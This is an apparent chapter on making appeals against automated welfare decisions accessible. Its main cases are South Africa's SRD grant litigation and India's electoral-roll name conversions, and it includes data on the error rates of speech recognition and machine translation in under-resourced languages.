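Pakistan's judges had each case in front of them, but an official usually looks at a refused applicant's file again only if she appeals. Appealing is hard for someone who is offline, has little money and may not know about the refusal.

Five steps have to succeed for an appeal to correct a wrongly denied payment. The claimant has to learn of the decision, understand the reason well enough to dispute it, and file an appeal in time. Someone with the power to change the decision then has to hear the claimant and decide correctly, and the agency has to pay while the money still helps. An appeal is accessible if people without a smartphone, a data plan or much schooling can get through all five steps.

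Suppose that software wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and that each step loses a moderate share of those who reach it.

| Step | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Learns of the refusal | 80% | 800 |
| Understands the reason | 70% | 560 |
| Files an appeal in time | 60% | 336 |
| Gets a correct decision | 60% | 202 |
| Receives the money in time | 85% | 171 |

Although no single step looks disastrous, 829 of the 1,000 people never get what they are legally owed. Raising the share who file from 60 to 90 per cent would increase the number paid from 171 to 257. Even if all five shares were 90 per cent, only 590 people would be paid.

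How much an improvement helps depends on which step is weakest. Perfecting a step that 60 per cent of people get through can raise the total by two-thirds at most. If only 1 per cent get through a step, the total cannot exceed 1 per cent, however much the other four improve.

### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to adults aged 18 to 59 who have almost no income. The government introduced it in May 2020, at R350, for people whom the pandemic had left without work, and has extended it ever since. About 8.5 million people receive it (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*).

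Software at the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks every applicant against the records of the tax service, the unemployment insurance fund, the student aid scheme and the population register. Each month it also checks whether more than R624 has come into their bank account. The regulations call this a "proxy means test", but the software only looks up records.

The bank check counts every deposit as financial means. The Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), a think tank, took the government to court over the grant. Its *SRD court case synopsis* (2023) describes applicants who were refused because they had received child maintenance, money they were holding for relatives, or gifts from friends that kept them from going hungry.

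The High Court judgment in that case, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), describes how the rules tightened. In August 2021 the minister moved appeals online and barred people from submitting new evidence with them. In April 2022 new regulations also made applications online-only, cut the income limit from R595 to R350, and gave the bank check priority wherever it conflicted with a database. Applications fell from 15.8 million in March 2022 to 8.1 million in April, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million.

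SASSA approved 69 per cent of applications in both months, so nearly all of the fall came from people who did not apply. Some may have been put off by the lower limit and others by the online form, but the totals don't show how many were in each group. No appeal could have helped either group, because SASSA had not refused them anything. allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes a larger fall, from 16 million people to 5.6 million, but it compares everyone who benefited in the grant's early stages with approvals in a single month.

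Black Sash, a South African rights organisation, sued in June 2022, and the minister settled by raising the limit to R624. By March 2023, SASSA was approving 8.3 million of 14 million applicants, or 59 per cent. Appeals had become more important because refusals were now the larger problem.

### An appeal that repeats the check

A refused applicant had 90 days to appeal, again only online. The Citizen, a South African newspaper, reported in 2024 that she needed the identity number or phone number from her application, a PIN that SASSA sent to that phone number, and a reason chosen from a list. The result came by text message within 90 days. If she had lost that SIM card since applying, she might not receive the PIN she needed to appeal.

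Her appeal went to an Independent Tribunal, which the Parliament of South Africa describes as an impartial body separate from SASSA. But the regulations did not let her submit anything that SASSA did not already have when she applied. If the unemployment fund wrongly listed a woman as receiving benefits, she could deny it but could not attach a letter from the fund. According to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026), the High Court found that appeals repeated the same flawed checks. The tribunal relied largely on SASSA's data, so its members had little way of knowing when the data were wrong.

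The number of appeals also makes it unlikely that people read most of them. IEJ reports that from July to October 2022, between 1.2 and 1.5 million appeals a month disputed a finding that the applicant had too much money. At 15 minutes each, even 1.2 million appeals a month would take 1,875 full-time reviewers. All the appeals against this finding failed. Across all grounds, between 0.5 and 0.83 per cent of appeals succeeded.

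Later results were little better. The Citizen reports that the tribunal approved about 112,000 of roughly 10 million appeals in the last financial year, which is 1.1 per cent, not the 2 per cent given in the article. John Mokoele, who directs appeals at the Department of Social Development, said most appellants now realised that appealing "may not yield positive results" because of the department's checks. He meant this as evidence that the checks worked, but it would probably discourage hungry applicants from appealing.

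Approval did not guarantee payment either. Damons (2023) reported in *Over a million people who qualify for the R350 grant* that SASSA was paying only 85 per cent of the people it had approved. IEJ traces part of the problem to the payment routes for people without a personal bank account. In May 2023, 350,000 people were waiting to be paid through their phones and nearly 500,000 through the state-owned Postbank.

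### What the High Court ordered

IEJ and #PayTheGrants, an organisation of grant recipients and applicants, brought the case in 2023 with sworn statements from 79 people. Twala ruled for them on 23 January 2025. He held that SASSA must accept applications at its offices, that only money received regularly counts as income, and that the database and bank checks were both unlawful. He also found that the state had used the checks to keep the number of recipients down, which the Treasury denied.

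His remedy for appeals was to strike the word "not" from the rule that an appellant "may not" submit new evidence. The state had already conceded that the appeal was too narrow and should become a complete rehearing.

The order opens SASSA's offices to people who want to apply, but leaves in place the separate rule that they must appeal on the electronic platform. Even if the state loses its case, a woman without a phone could apply at a counter but would still have to go online to dispute the decision. The litigants had not asked the court to change the appeal rule.

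Twala criticised the bank check for ignoring why money had arrived, but he also objected to letting officials decide at their own discretion what to do when the bank and the databases disagreed. Both objections are reasonable. Reviewers need the freedom to listen to an explanation, but they also need a rule about which explanations count. Without that rule, different officials can reach different decisions about two people with the same deposit.

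### The state's appeal

Twala himself gave the state permission to appeal in March 2025, citing the case's "complexity and seriousness" (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). Under South African law, an appeal normally suspends the order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. Three months later, the department was still waiting for the judgment before it could settle its policy (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

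The state's main argument is cost. BizCommunity's *SRD Grant Future In Spotlight As Treasury Challenges Court Order* (2026) reports the Treasury's estimate that paying 16.8 million people at the grant's current value would cost R70.6 billion a year, compared with R35.2 billion in March 2025. The R70.6 billion figure matches the old grant value of R350. At the current R370, the cost would be about R74.6 billion. Paying 18 million people an amount adjusted for inflation would cost R93.5 billion. At the hearing, the Treasury's lawyer, Gilbert Marcus, gave a range of R93 billion to R139 billion, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rose.

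Jason Brickhill, for IEJ and #PayTheGrants, replied that the Treasury was showing the judges only the maximum cost. His clients wanted gradual increases, and the R20 increase in 2024 had cost about R2 billion, less than 1 per cent of spending on social grants.

Most of these sums would pay for a more generous grant for more people. Reviewing appeals properly would cost far less. Ten million appeals a year at 15 minutes each would take about 1,300 full-time reviewers. At R500,000 a year per reviewer, that would cost R650 million, or about 2 per cent of what the grant cost in March 2025. But accurate appeals would also add recipients, at R4,440 a year each. The more mistakes the software has made, the more it costs to correct them, so a department with a fixed budget has a reason to keep its appeals narrow.

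Herman van Eeden, for the department and SASSA, said that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". He is right about the monthly checks, since spending five minutes a month on each of the roughly 15 million people on the system would take about 7,800 officials. But software could run the checks while people heard the disputes. The state's objection to the order itself is stronger, because the order strikes down the database and bank checks altogether and would leave SASSA relying mainly on applicants' own declarations and questionnaires. The litigants had offered the court a milder option for the bank check, in which SASSA would report on how it was fixing the faults and disregard the results until they were fixed.

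Judge Pieter Meyer asked why SASSA could not help people "without the means to even buy a cellphone" at its offices. Marcus pointed to self-help kiosks in SASSA offices, call centres, email assistance and community outreach. According to BizCommunity, the department had also argued that staffed offices would need tenders, buildings and more employees. But people can already apply in person for every other social grant, so SASSA would be adding to existing queues, not setting up a new service.

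The department also argued that applicants evidently had digital access, because the litigants relied on complaints that applicants had posted on X. This argument was weak because the complaints showed only that the people who posted them had access, not that other applicants did.

Van Eeden acknowledged that out-of-date databases could wrongly exclude people, but said that they could appeal and have the information corrected. But the regulations Twala examined barred the evidence needed to correct it. The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the case as a friend of the court to advise the judges, argued for safeguards around automated grant decisions, according to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026). Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), two lawyers from the centre representing the Global Center, add in *Flawed Sassa grant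 algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* that checks without human review miss the context of informal livelihoods.

IEJ's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) says the Treasury has used budget conditions to press SASSA into extending similar bank and database checks beyond the relief grant, to grants for children, older people and people with disabilities. This is one side's account, but if it is right, the court's decision will affect many more people than the relief grant does.

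### What 33 per cent and 99 per cent imply together

*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the litigants told the court that the databases wrongly exclude 33 per cent and that the tribunal rejects 99 per cent of appeals. The litigants called the two figures a "massive red flag".

The 33 per cent is an estimated share of eligible applicants, not of refusals. The High Court papers cite a similar 2021 estimate by a South African research unit that 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35 per cent, were wrongly rejected. The unit inferred this from officials' remarks that the employment data were one to two years old and from how often people change jobs. Its estimate also predates the rule that gave the bank check priority.

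The 99 per cent rejection rate comes from real decisions, but it would not be alarming by itself, because even a tribunal that made no mistakes would reject nearly everyone if nearly everyone who appealed was ineligible.

In March 2023, SASSA approved 8.3 million of 14 million applicants and left out 5.7 million. The table uses the later success rate of 1.1 per cent to show how many errors appeals could have corrected at most, counting every successful appeal as deserved. The ca‌lculation assumes that everyone approved was eligible and that the people who appealed resembled everyone refused.

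| If the checks exclude this share of eligible applicants | Wrong refusals | Share of refusals that are wrong | Most errors that appeals could correct, among those who appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 4.1 million | 72% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 920,000 | 16% | 7% |
| 1% | 84,000 | 1.5% | 76% |

The tribunal could have corrected every error it saw only if the checks wrongly excluded fewer than about 0.8 per cent of eligible applicants. A rate that low seems unlikely, since both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, according to Twala. The litigants' conclusion therefore holds even if their figure of 33 per cent is several times too high. If that figure is right, the share of people who get a correct decision in the illustrative chain falls from 60 per cent to 1.6 per cent, and the number who get their money falls from 171 to about 5.

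What the success rate shows depends somewhat on assumptions about who appeals. SASSA reassesses people monthly, so an ineligible person may appeal repeatedly and lower the rate. But people who know the software made a mistake are probably more likely to appeal, which makes a rate of 1.1 per cent look worse.

The two sides also disagree about who is eligible. The Treasury gives the example of a person who gets a gift of R1,000 in one month and nothing in the next. The Treasury would pay her only for the second month, while Twala would pay her for both. Under the Treasury's rule, a tribunal would be right to reject her appeal for the first month even after a careful hearing, so only a change in the rule would help her.

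### Help at a desk, on the phone and in speech

An assisted channel is a way to apply or appeal with a person's help. South Africa's self-help kiosks provide a screen and a connection for people who can use a form but have no phone. They do less for people who can't read the form, who still have to pay for the trip. A call centre agent can explain a refusal if the agent can see which record caused it. Neither kiosks nor call centres would have done much about the 99 per cent, because a better-completed form would have gone through the same check.

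India's Supreme Court addressed both access to digital services and the power to correct wrong rejections in *Pragya Prasun v Union of India* (April 2025). Acid attack survivors could not pass banks' digital identity checks because the software required them to blink at a camera to prove they were live people. The court held that access to digital services is part of the constitutional right to life. It told regulators and banks to accept proof other than blinking and to keep a paper option open. It also called for failed checks to be reviewed by an officer who could override the software's rejection. Without that override, people using the paper option would have depended on whichever clerk typed their details into the same system.

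Giving the reasons for a decision aloud is probably the cheapest improvement. The widow who was wrongly matched to a salary received a message with a reason code. She could instead get a recorded call in her own language, saying that the office believes she earns a salary from a named employer and asking her to press a key if that is false. She would learn of the decision, understand it and start an appeal in one call. The agency would have to confirm who had picked up before mentioning her income, since many people share phones. There is little direct evidence on how much spoken reasons increase appeals, but the agency could easily test this by giving half of refused applicants the call and half the usual text message.

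Oral hearings help people who can explain their case aloud but not in writing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required officials to offer a hearing before they stopped someone's welfare payments. The Court considered written submissions unrealistic for most recipients because they lacked the education to write effectively. Officials can hold a hearing by phone, without a courtroom or travel. For example, a reviewer looking at a claimant's bank record could ask who sent a deposit of R700 and why. The answer would give the reviewer evidence that the software lacks. However, reviewers may start to favour people who speak confidently.

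### Paralegals and advice offices

A paralegal, a trained adviser who is not a lawyer, can explain the notice, file the appeal, collect the evidence and follow up on the payment. South Africa's regulations allow someone to lodge an appeal on another person's behalf, although the PIN still goes to the applicant's phone.

In Telangana, the non-profit traced a car's registration to its real owner, which no official had done for the rickshaw puller's family. In South Africa, Twala noted that the state had not answered the grant applicants' sworn statements about database errors, and Black Sash's case led to a higher income limit for everyone. These cases became known because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how the average client fares.

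Two randomised trials of free legal help had more mixed results. Justin Sandefur and Bilal Siddiqi found that people in rural Liberia who received free paralegal help with legal disputes reported fairer outcomes, fewer bribes and better-fed households. Most of those disputes were with relatives or neighbours, not a government agency. James Greiner and Cassandra Pattanayak studied offers of free representation by Harvard law students to people in Massachusetts who were appealing over unemployment benefits. The offer made no statistically significant difference to whether they won, and it delayed their cases.

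The two results are compatible. The Massachusetts claimants had already reached a hearing, most of them won with or without the offer, and many in the comparison group found a representative elsewhere. Legal help probably makes the most difference when people would otherwise never file, or when nobody at the agency will look for the evidence. But even a skilled paralegal could have done little for a South African appellant while the rules barred new evidence.

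If one in ten of the 5.7 million people left out in March 2023 wanted help with one appeal, and each adviser could handle eight appeals a day, the country would need about 320 advisers for a year. A national programme could provide that many, but a few charities could not. Helpers can charge for a free service or keep a client's PIN, so an agency that relies on them should register them and tell applicants what the help costs.

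### Who has to prove it

When evidence is missing, the party with the burden of proof loses. This happens often where records are poor, so who bears the burden can decide more cases than the reviewers' judgment of the evidence.

Suppose that 1,000 people appeal, that SASSA wrongly refused half of them, and that the file is enough to settle 300 cases correctly, but there is nothing to settle the other 700.

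| Who must prove their case | Wrong refusals that stand | Ineligible people paid |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 350 | 0 |
| The agency, which looks for nothing further | 0 | 350 |
| The agency, which finds proof in six of every seven open cases | 0 | 50 |

The last row shows why the agency should bear the burden of proof. The agency can ask the unemployment fund for the date and amount of the last payment, while the applicant would have to prove that she receives nothing. Twala called it "absurd" to expect applicants to update databases that belong to the government. Bearing the burden also gives the agency a reason to keep those databases current, since it will otherwise lose appeals.

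Bank deposits are different because SASSA can prove that R700 arrived, but only the applicant knows that her sister sent it for a funeral. A sensible rule would make the agency show that the record is hers and up to date, then accept her explanation of a deposit unless something contradicts it. Some people will lie, as the Treasury fears, but SASSA could check a random sample of explanations. The rule is harder to apply to a proxy means test such as the one that sets Kenyan health premiums, because the estimate can be wrong even when every answer is true.

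### Payment while the appeal is pending

A South African who is wrongly refused a grant loses R1,110 in payments during a three-month appeal. The agency could pay people while they wait. In *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, do Nascimento proposes a version of this for cases that an AI system refers to a person, with harmful consequences normally paused until the review takes place.

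Whether to pay depends on how likely the appellant is to be eligible. If a month wrongly without the grant does k times as much harm as a month wrongly paid, paying is better when:

share of appellants who are eligible > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

With k at nine, payment makes sense if more than one appellant in ten is eligible. But if every appeal automatically led to three months of payments, nearly everyone would file one. Three months of payments to all 5.7 million people left out in March 2023 would cost about R6.3 billion, and many of those people would be ineligible.

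A government could limit the payments to people who were already receiving the grant when a new check removed them, and to one appeal per reason. These people have passed checks before, so they are more likely to be eligible, and they have planned around the money. New applicants could get back pay and a short deadline for the decision. If the tribunal missed the deadline, that could count in the applicant's favour, so the state would bear the cost of the delay instead of her.

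### Measuring the queue

A tribunal can appear fast even when most of its cases are undecided. In a 2022 written reply to parliament, published by People's Assembly, South Africa's minister said the tribunal had received 3,595,147 appeals over the relief grant and decided 516,442 of them. It had finished all the June appeals while 2.5 million from April and May were still open. An average waiting time based only on decided cases would have left out 86 per cent of the appeals, so a useful measure includes the age of every open case.

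Canada's Social Security Tribunal publishes the number of appeals it receives and concludes each year. Its *Caseload statistics* reports 6,614 appeals received and 6,222 concluded in the year to March 2026, so the backlog grew by 392. The year before, the tribunal concluded 882 more appeals than it received. Anyone can use these figures to check whether it is keeping up. South Africa's tribunal receives about 10 million appeals a year, so it takes in Canada's annual total in roughly six hours.

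National totals still do not show who is waiting. Do Nascimento recommends breaking the figures down by language, channel and place, and reporting both the 90th percentile of waiting times, which nine in ten cases do not exceed, and the oldest open case. The following figures, for an invented tribunal with 1,000 appeals, show why.

| Channel and language | Appeals | Median wait | 90th percentile | Oldest open case | Decisions overturned |
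|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, English | 800 | 10 days | 20 days | 45 days | 8% |
| Phone, isiZulu | 150 | 25 days | 60 days | 120 days | 15% |
| Office desk, Tshivenda | 50 | 70 days | 180 days | 400 days | 30% |

The median wait for the whole tribunal would be about 12 days, which hides the much longer wait for someone who appeals in Tshivenda at a desk. That person typically waits more than two months, perhaps because only one reviewer speaks the language and he also covers for colleagues. The last column suggests that the software makes more mistakes about this group, though it could also mean that only people with strong cases persist for so long. The tribunal could check which explanation is right by reviewing a random sample of refusals issued to Tshivenda speakers, including people who never appealed.

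do Nascimento would also count open cases per qualified reviewer, people who give up, and people who return with the same problem. Someone who abandons her appeal after six months otherwise improves the statistics by leaving the queue. He suggests a 30-day trial before launch, using past cases, to estimate how many an office would have to review each day, followed by a maximum age for any case. When a case passes that age, the office would have to add staff, refer fewer cases to people or pause the automation.

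## Review in the languages people speak

An appeal that reaches a reviewer quickly can still fail if the applicant and the reviewer do not share a language. The applicant may be unable to read the reasons in the notice, so she never learns what to dispute. Her complaint or testimony may change meaning when it is translated into the office's language. The reviewer may also misread the papers in her file. Fixing one of these problems may not be enough. Interpreters at hearings, for example, do not help people who threw the notice away because they could not read it.

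### Whether the person understood the reason

A translated notice may leave the reason for a decision as unclear as before. If the widow's notice read "Income above threshold" in flawless Santali, a language of eastern India, she still would not know that the office had confused her with a salaried woman in the city.

Teach-back, a method from medicine, tests whether a person has understood an explanation. The official explains the decision, then asks the person to say in her own words what the office decided, why, and what she can do about it by when. If the widow answers that the office thinks she works at a bank and that she has until the 30th to tell them she doesn't, she has understood. If she answers that her papers were bad, the official explains the decision differently and asks again. Asking "do you understand?" is a much weaker test because many people will say yes to an official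 whether or not they understood.

Teach-back, in which an official calls each person refused and asks them to restate the decision in their own words, would take about two full-time officials for 10,000 refusals a month at two minutes a call. A ministry could instead test each standard notice on thirty people before using it, and rewrite any notice that many of them cannot restate.

The evidence for teach-back comes from clinics. In 2003 Dean Schillinger and colleagues reported on recorded visits between doctors and diabetic patients with low health literacy. The doctors checked understanding in only 12 of the 61 visits in which they introduced something new. Patients whose doctors checked had better-controlled blood sugar, but those doctors may have been more careful in other ways. The study can't show whether teach-back would help people win appeals.

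### Software that listens and translates

Speech recognition turns speech into text, and machine translation turns the text into another language. Both add an automated output to a case that already has one. If the widow says "I do not work there" and the software drops the "not", the transcript will seem to confirm the false salary match. The reviewer can't find the mistake by rereading the transcript, so someone has to compare it with what she said.

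The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

The software's error rate is a rough guide to harm, though a high rate is still a warning. If a man says "My brother does not live with us" and the software leaves out "not", the error rate is 14 per cent (one word in seven), but his meaning is reversed. If it writes "doesn't" for "does not", the rate is 29 per cent and the meaning is intact.

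*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 systems on unscripted, phone-style conversations in 15 Indian languages, with 36,691 speakers, and describes 20 per cent as a common threshold for practical use. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) covers talk about farming, and *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) compares four systems on 17 Indian languages. For West Africa, *Nufo* (Keli, Sanogo and colleagues, 2026) tests Ewe, which has millions of speakers, and *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (Chen, Adeleke and Downey, 2026) tests Yoruba, which has tens of millions.

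| Language | Speech | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Conversation | 5.0% | Bhogale and colleagues |
| Telugu | Conversation | 18.2% | Bhogale and colleagues |
| Bhojpuri | Conversation | 18.4% | Bhogale and colleagues |
| Maithili | Conversation | 24.7% | Bhogale and colleagues |
| Telugu | Farming | 33.2% | *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition* |
| Odia | Farming | 35.1% | *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition* |
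| Santali | One small test set | 57.3% | *SraVaani 1.0* |
| Ewe | Pooled recordings | 38.0% | Keli and colleagues |
| Yoruba | Research test | 78.8% | Chen and colleagues |

The Indian figures are for the best system on each test. The rows are only loosely comparable, because Bhogale and colleagues accepted alternative spellings, which lowers the error rate, and the Santali test used about seven minutes of audio. The Yoruba figure looks worse than it is because many of the wrong words were nearly right, and the error rate counted by characters was 30.5 per cent.

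The choice of system matters at least as much as the language. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 public models on 39 African languages. The best two had median word error rates of 32 and 34 per cent, but Whisper large-v3, a widely used model from OpenAI, had a median of 98 per cent. An office that installed Whisper without testing it locally could get transcripts in which nearly every word is wrong.

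Speech in benefits offices is also harder to recognise than the speech in most tests. In the Indian test, Amazon's system got 10 per cent of words wrong in utterances longer than five seconds and 19 per cent wrong in those shorter than two. Many answers to an official's questions are just a name, a date or "no". Error rates were 55 to 65 per cent for Chhattisgarhi speakers who had migrated to Tamil Nadu.

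### Names, dates, "not" and "brother"

A benefits case often depends on a few words, such as a name, a month, an amount, a "not" and a family relation. If the software gets each word wrong 5 per cent of the time, as in Hindi, it gets all five right in about 77 per cent of statements (0.95⁵). At the Maithili error rate of about 25 per cent, it gets all five right in about 24 per cent. These estimates are rough because errors cluster and software usually makes more errors on names than on common words.

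An overall error rate counts these words the same as any others, but a tester can weight them more heavily. The farming benchmark also reports an error rate that gives agricultural terms extra weight. On Telugu, Sarvam AI's system had an ordinary error rate of 46.5 per cent and a weighted rate of 32.5 per cent, so it recognised farming terms more accurately than other words. A welfare agency could test systems in the same way before buying one, with extra weight on names, dates, amounts and negation.

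Name errors in translation are often serious. *REBEAL* (2026) reports that they made up 16.5 per cent of machine errors from Hebrew into English. Across human and machine translations for that pair, assessors rated 38 per cent of name errors as major, compared with only one of several thousand style errors in a large English–German set. Simple automatic checks were poor at identifying name errors. When a rule selected errors where a name in the original was missing from the translation, only 18 per cent were name errors. These languages are well resourced, so the figures don't apply directly to Maithili or Ewe.

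A translated date can be wrong even when the software copies every digit correctly. A woman whose papers give her birth year as 1950 in the Ethiopian calendar was born in 1957 or 1958 in the Gregorian calendar. If the translation leaves the year unchanged, her pension eligibility will be based on an age that is seven or eight years too high.

Kinship terms vary between languages. In Bengali, "dada" means an elder brother, while in Hindi it means a father's father, so a Hindi-speaking official could mistake two brothers for a grandfather and grandson. In Yoruba, only tone distinguishes "ọkọ", a husband, from "ọkọ̀", a vehicle. Chen and colleagues found tone the hardest part of the language for software. Confusing these two words could affect a household's food card, which can depend on whether the household has a vehicle.

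*Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) points out that dropped negations and wrong numbers are hard to spot because the sentence still reads well. Better translation software may make such errors harder to spot for a while. *NSL-MT* (2025) describes a training method for translation into three West African languages, Zarma, Bambara and Fulfulde. The method cut errors of word form by 73 per cent and errors of sentence structure by 68 per cent, but errors of meaning by only 3 per cent. A reviewer who relies on clumsy grammar to spot bad translations would have fewer such clues, while most errors of meaning would remain.

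### A pronoun and a surname

In 2020 a US court refused asylum to a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan because her written application did not match her interviews. She had told interviewers that she went through one event alone, but in the application other people seemed to be with her. Uma Mirkhail, a translator who later reviewed the documents, found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we", according to Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023). The judge had treated this translation error as evidence of lying. Mirkhail could find the error because she read both languages, which the judge presumably did not.

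Nobody knows how common such cases are. One translator estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40 per cent of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on (Taipei Times, 2023), but translators tend to see the cases that have already gone wrong.

In West Bengal, a much larger case concerns the right to vote. In late 2025 the Election Commission of India began rebuilding the state's electoral roll, and asked voters to show that they or a relative were on the 2002 roll. Most of the old records were in Bengali. The Reporters' Collective found that software converted them into English, compared them with voters' new forms, and marked 13.1 million people as suspicious. Some had improbable family trees, but many were flagged only because the software spelled a name differently. Families of the Oraon community write their surname "Xalxo" in English, but the software produced "Khalkho".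 eNewsroom's *From Banerjee to ‘Byneerjnzee’* describes a voter whose father's surname was changed in this way. Deccan Herald reported that other voters had to explain why they were called Mukherjee and their fathers Mukhopadhyay, which are two forms of the same name.

Language then hindered the review. Counsel for the state told the Supreme Court that the published list gave the reasons only as "cryptic codes", according to Supreme Court Observer's *West Bengal SIR*. Registration officers and a few deputies signed 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. A judge remarked that officers the commission had brought in had limited familiarity with Bengali. When the court later called in judges from two neighbouring states, it dismissed the worry that they would struggle with the language, Verdictum reports. The court expected the work to take about 80 days even if each judge handled 250 cases a day, at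 under two minutes per case.

The Supreme Court of India, in *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India & Ors* (2026), made it easier for people to be heard. It told officials to post the names in village and block offices, hear people in person, and accept a representative whose authority letter carried only a thumbprint. These steps help people who cannot read, but a posted name doesn't tell them what the software flagged as wrong.

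Subrata Gupta, the commission's special observer for the state, admitted to The Wire that the software made errors but said hearings could correct them. Judicial officers later removed 2.7 million people, of whom about 700,000 appealed, The Wire reports. According to Bar and Bench's *West Bengal SIR* (2026), tribunals had decided only 2 per cent of all appeals by 7 August, and 91 per cent of those decisions left the voter on the roll. The 91 per cent includes failed challenges to other people's registration, so it is not the success rate of removed voters. Bakshi's *West Bengal SIR* (2026) reports that in November the court told the tribunals to hear removed voters first.

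The published figures show that the conversion sent large numbers of people to hearings at their own expense, but they do not show how many lost their vote because of a converted name. The damage may go beyond voting, because a senior state official said that removed voters who had not appealed would get no benefits under any government scheme.

### A complaint service in 22 languages

India's national complaint portal, CPGRAMS, accepts complaints in 22 Indian languages and English about central ministries and state governments. Officials can reply in the complainant's language through Bhashini, the government's translation system. On 30 May 2026 the government added a voice chatbot, Samadhan Didi, which lets people speak their complaint. It asks follow-up questions and chooses the ministry and category, so people can reach the right department without knowing which one it is.

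The overall results look good. Press Information Bureau's *Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS)* (2026) reports an average of 14 days to close a complaint in 2026 and 76 per cent satisfaction in the first half of the year. But it doesn't break down either figure by language, and almost all of that half-year came before the chatbot. Outlook Money reports that states had 213,190 complaints pending at the end of May, 24 per cent more than in December.

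Tech Observer's *Centre launches Samadhan Didi voice chatbot for multilingual grievance filing* reports that the chatbot did not support Bhojpuri at launch, though the government plans to add it. About 50 million Indians gave Bhojpuri as their mother tongue in the 2011 census.

As an easy check, the chatbot could read each complaint back and ask the caller to confirm it. She would hear if a word such as "not" was missing. She could not check the translation that the official reads, so the service should also keep the recording of her complaint.

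### What the safeguards cost

The times below are illustrative, for a hearing that takes 20 minutes when both sides share a language.

| Safeguard | Extra cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human interpreter | 40 minutes of an interpreter, 20 more of the reviewer | Untrained interpreters' mistakes |
| Machine back-translation | Almost nothing | Errors that reverse on the way back |
| Recorded testimony | Storage, plus listening time in disputed cases | Anything nobody plays back |
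| Bilingual community worker | A few minutes for simple cases | Mistakes the worker is afraid to correct |
| Referral when confidence is low | Interpreter time for the cases referred | Errors the software is sure about |

The best evidence is for human interpreters, though it too comes from medicine. Glenn Flores and colleagues (2012) studied Spanish-speaking families in American emergency departments. Of the errors that professional interpreters made, 12 per cent could have affected the child's care, compared with 22 per cent for untrained interpreters. For professionals with at least 100 hours of training, the share was 2 per cent. Years of experience made no clear difference. Giving a bilingual clerk 100 hours of interpreter training may therefore be more worthwhile than it sounds.

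Using relatives as interpreters costs less than hiring professionals but is riskier. The United States has required asylum applicants to bring their own interpreters to interviews, and many who can't afford one bring family or friends. The ACLU of Florida warns that applicants may hold back painful facts in front of relatives or friends. The government also pays professionals to monitor the interpreters that applicants bring, which reduces its savings.

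Back-translation means translating a text into the second language and back again, then comparing the result with the original. It can expose a garbled sentence, but it would not have flagged the Oraon surname, because "Khalkho" converted back into Bengali script gives the same letters as before. Human translators also make mistakes, so a human reference translation can be wrong too. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) found 13 critical errors in the reference translations of a standard test set for Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar.

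Recording is the cheapest way to make later correction possible. Ten minutes of compressed speech takes about 1.2 megabytes, so a million such recordings would fit on one ordinary hard drive. The agency would have to protect the recordings and let appellants' helpers listen to them.

Local officials who speak the language can often settle a case on sight, but two officers in West Bengal had no safe way to use that knowledge. One told The Reporters' Collective that half of the voters called from his area would not have had to come if he had been allowed to choose. The other sent notices even for a one-syllable difference because he would "not risk it".

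Referral saves the most staff time if the software's confidence is a good guide to its errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 transcripts contain a serious mistake, and the 300 with the lowest confidence include 140 of them. At ten minutes each, checking those 300 would take 50 hours, compared with 167 for the whole batch. The other 60 faulty transcripts would go through unchecked. An agency has to measure how many it misses in each language, since a confidence threshold that works in Hindi may fail in Santali.

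### Which languages first

One objection is that no poor government can afford trained interpreters, tested software and clear notices in every language. India's 2011 census listed 121 languages with at least 10,000 speakers each. A ministry that promised these services in all 121 would probably deliver few of them well.

The objection is weaker than it seems where officials already speak the language. Counsel estimated that nearly 7 million of the West Bengal cases came from minor name mismatches. The state has about 80,000 local election officers, so each would have had roughly 90 such names to check, which would take an hour and a half at a minute per name.

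For other languages, a government can rank what it offers by how many people need the language and how much harm a wrong decision would do. Recording twenty standard refusal reasons or testing speech software costs about the same for 50,000 speakers as for 5 million, so both should start with the largest languages. Interpreters, by contrast, cost money only when somebody calls. If a tribunal hears 50 appeals a year in Tshivenda and each takes 40 minutes with an interpreter, it needs 33 hours of interpreting. One interpreter who spends 1,200 hours a year on calls could serve 36 such tribunals by phone.

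Offices should therefore decide who gets a human interpreter by how serious the decision is. A question about a payment date can wait for a translated text message, but a decision to stop someone's food or cash justifies a phone interpreter, even for a language with few speakers. Official speaker totals can also mislead. The Indian census counts Bhojpuri under Hindi, so a ministry that ranked languages by the headline totals would think its Hindi services already covered 50 million Bhojpuri speakers. A better measure is the number of applicants who cannot follow a hearing in any language the office offers. An office can start collecting this figure by asking each applicant which language they want to be heard in.

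## Review in which affected communities take part

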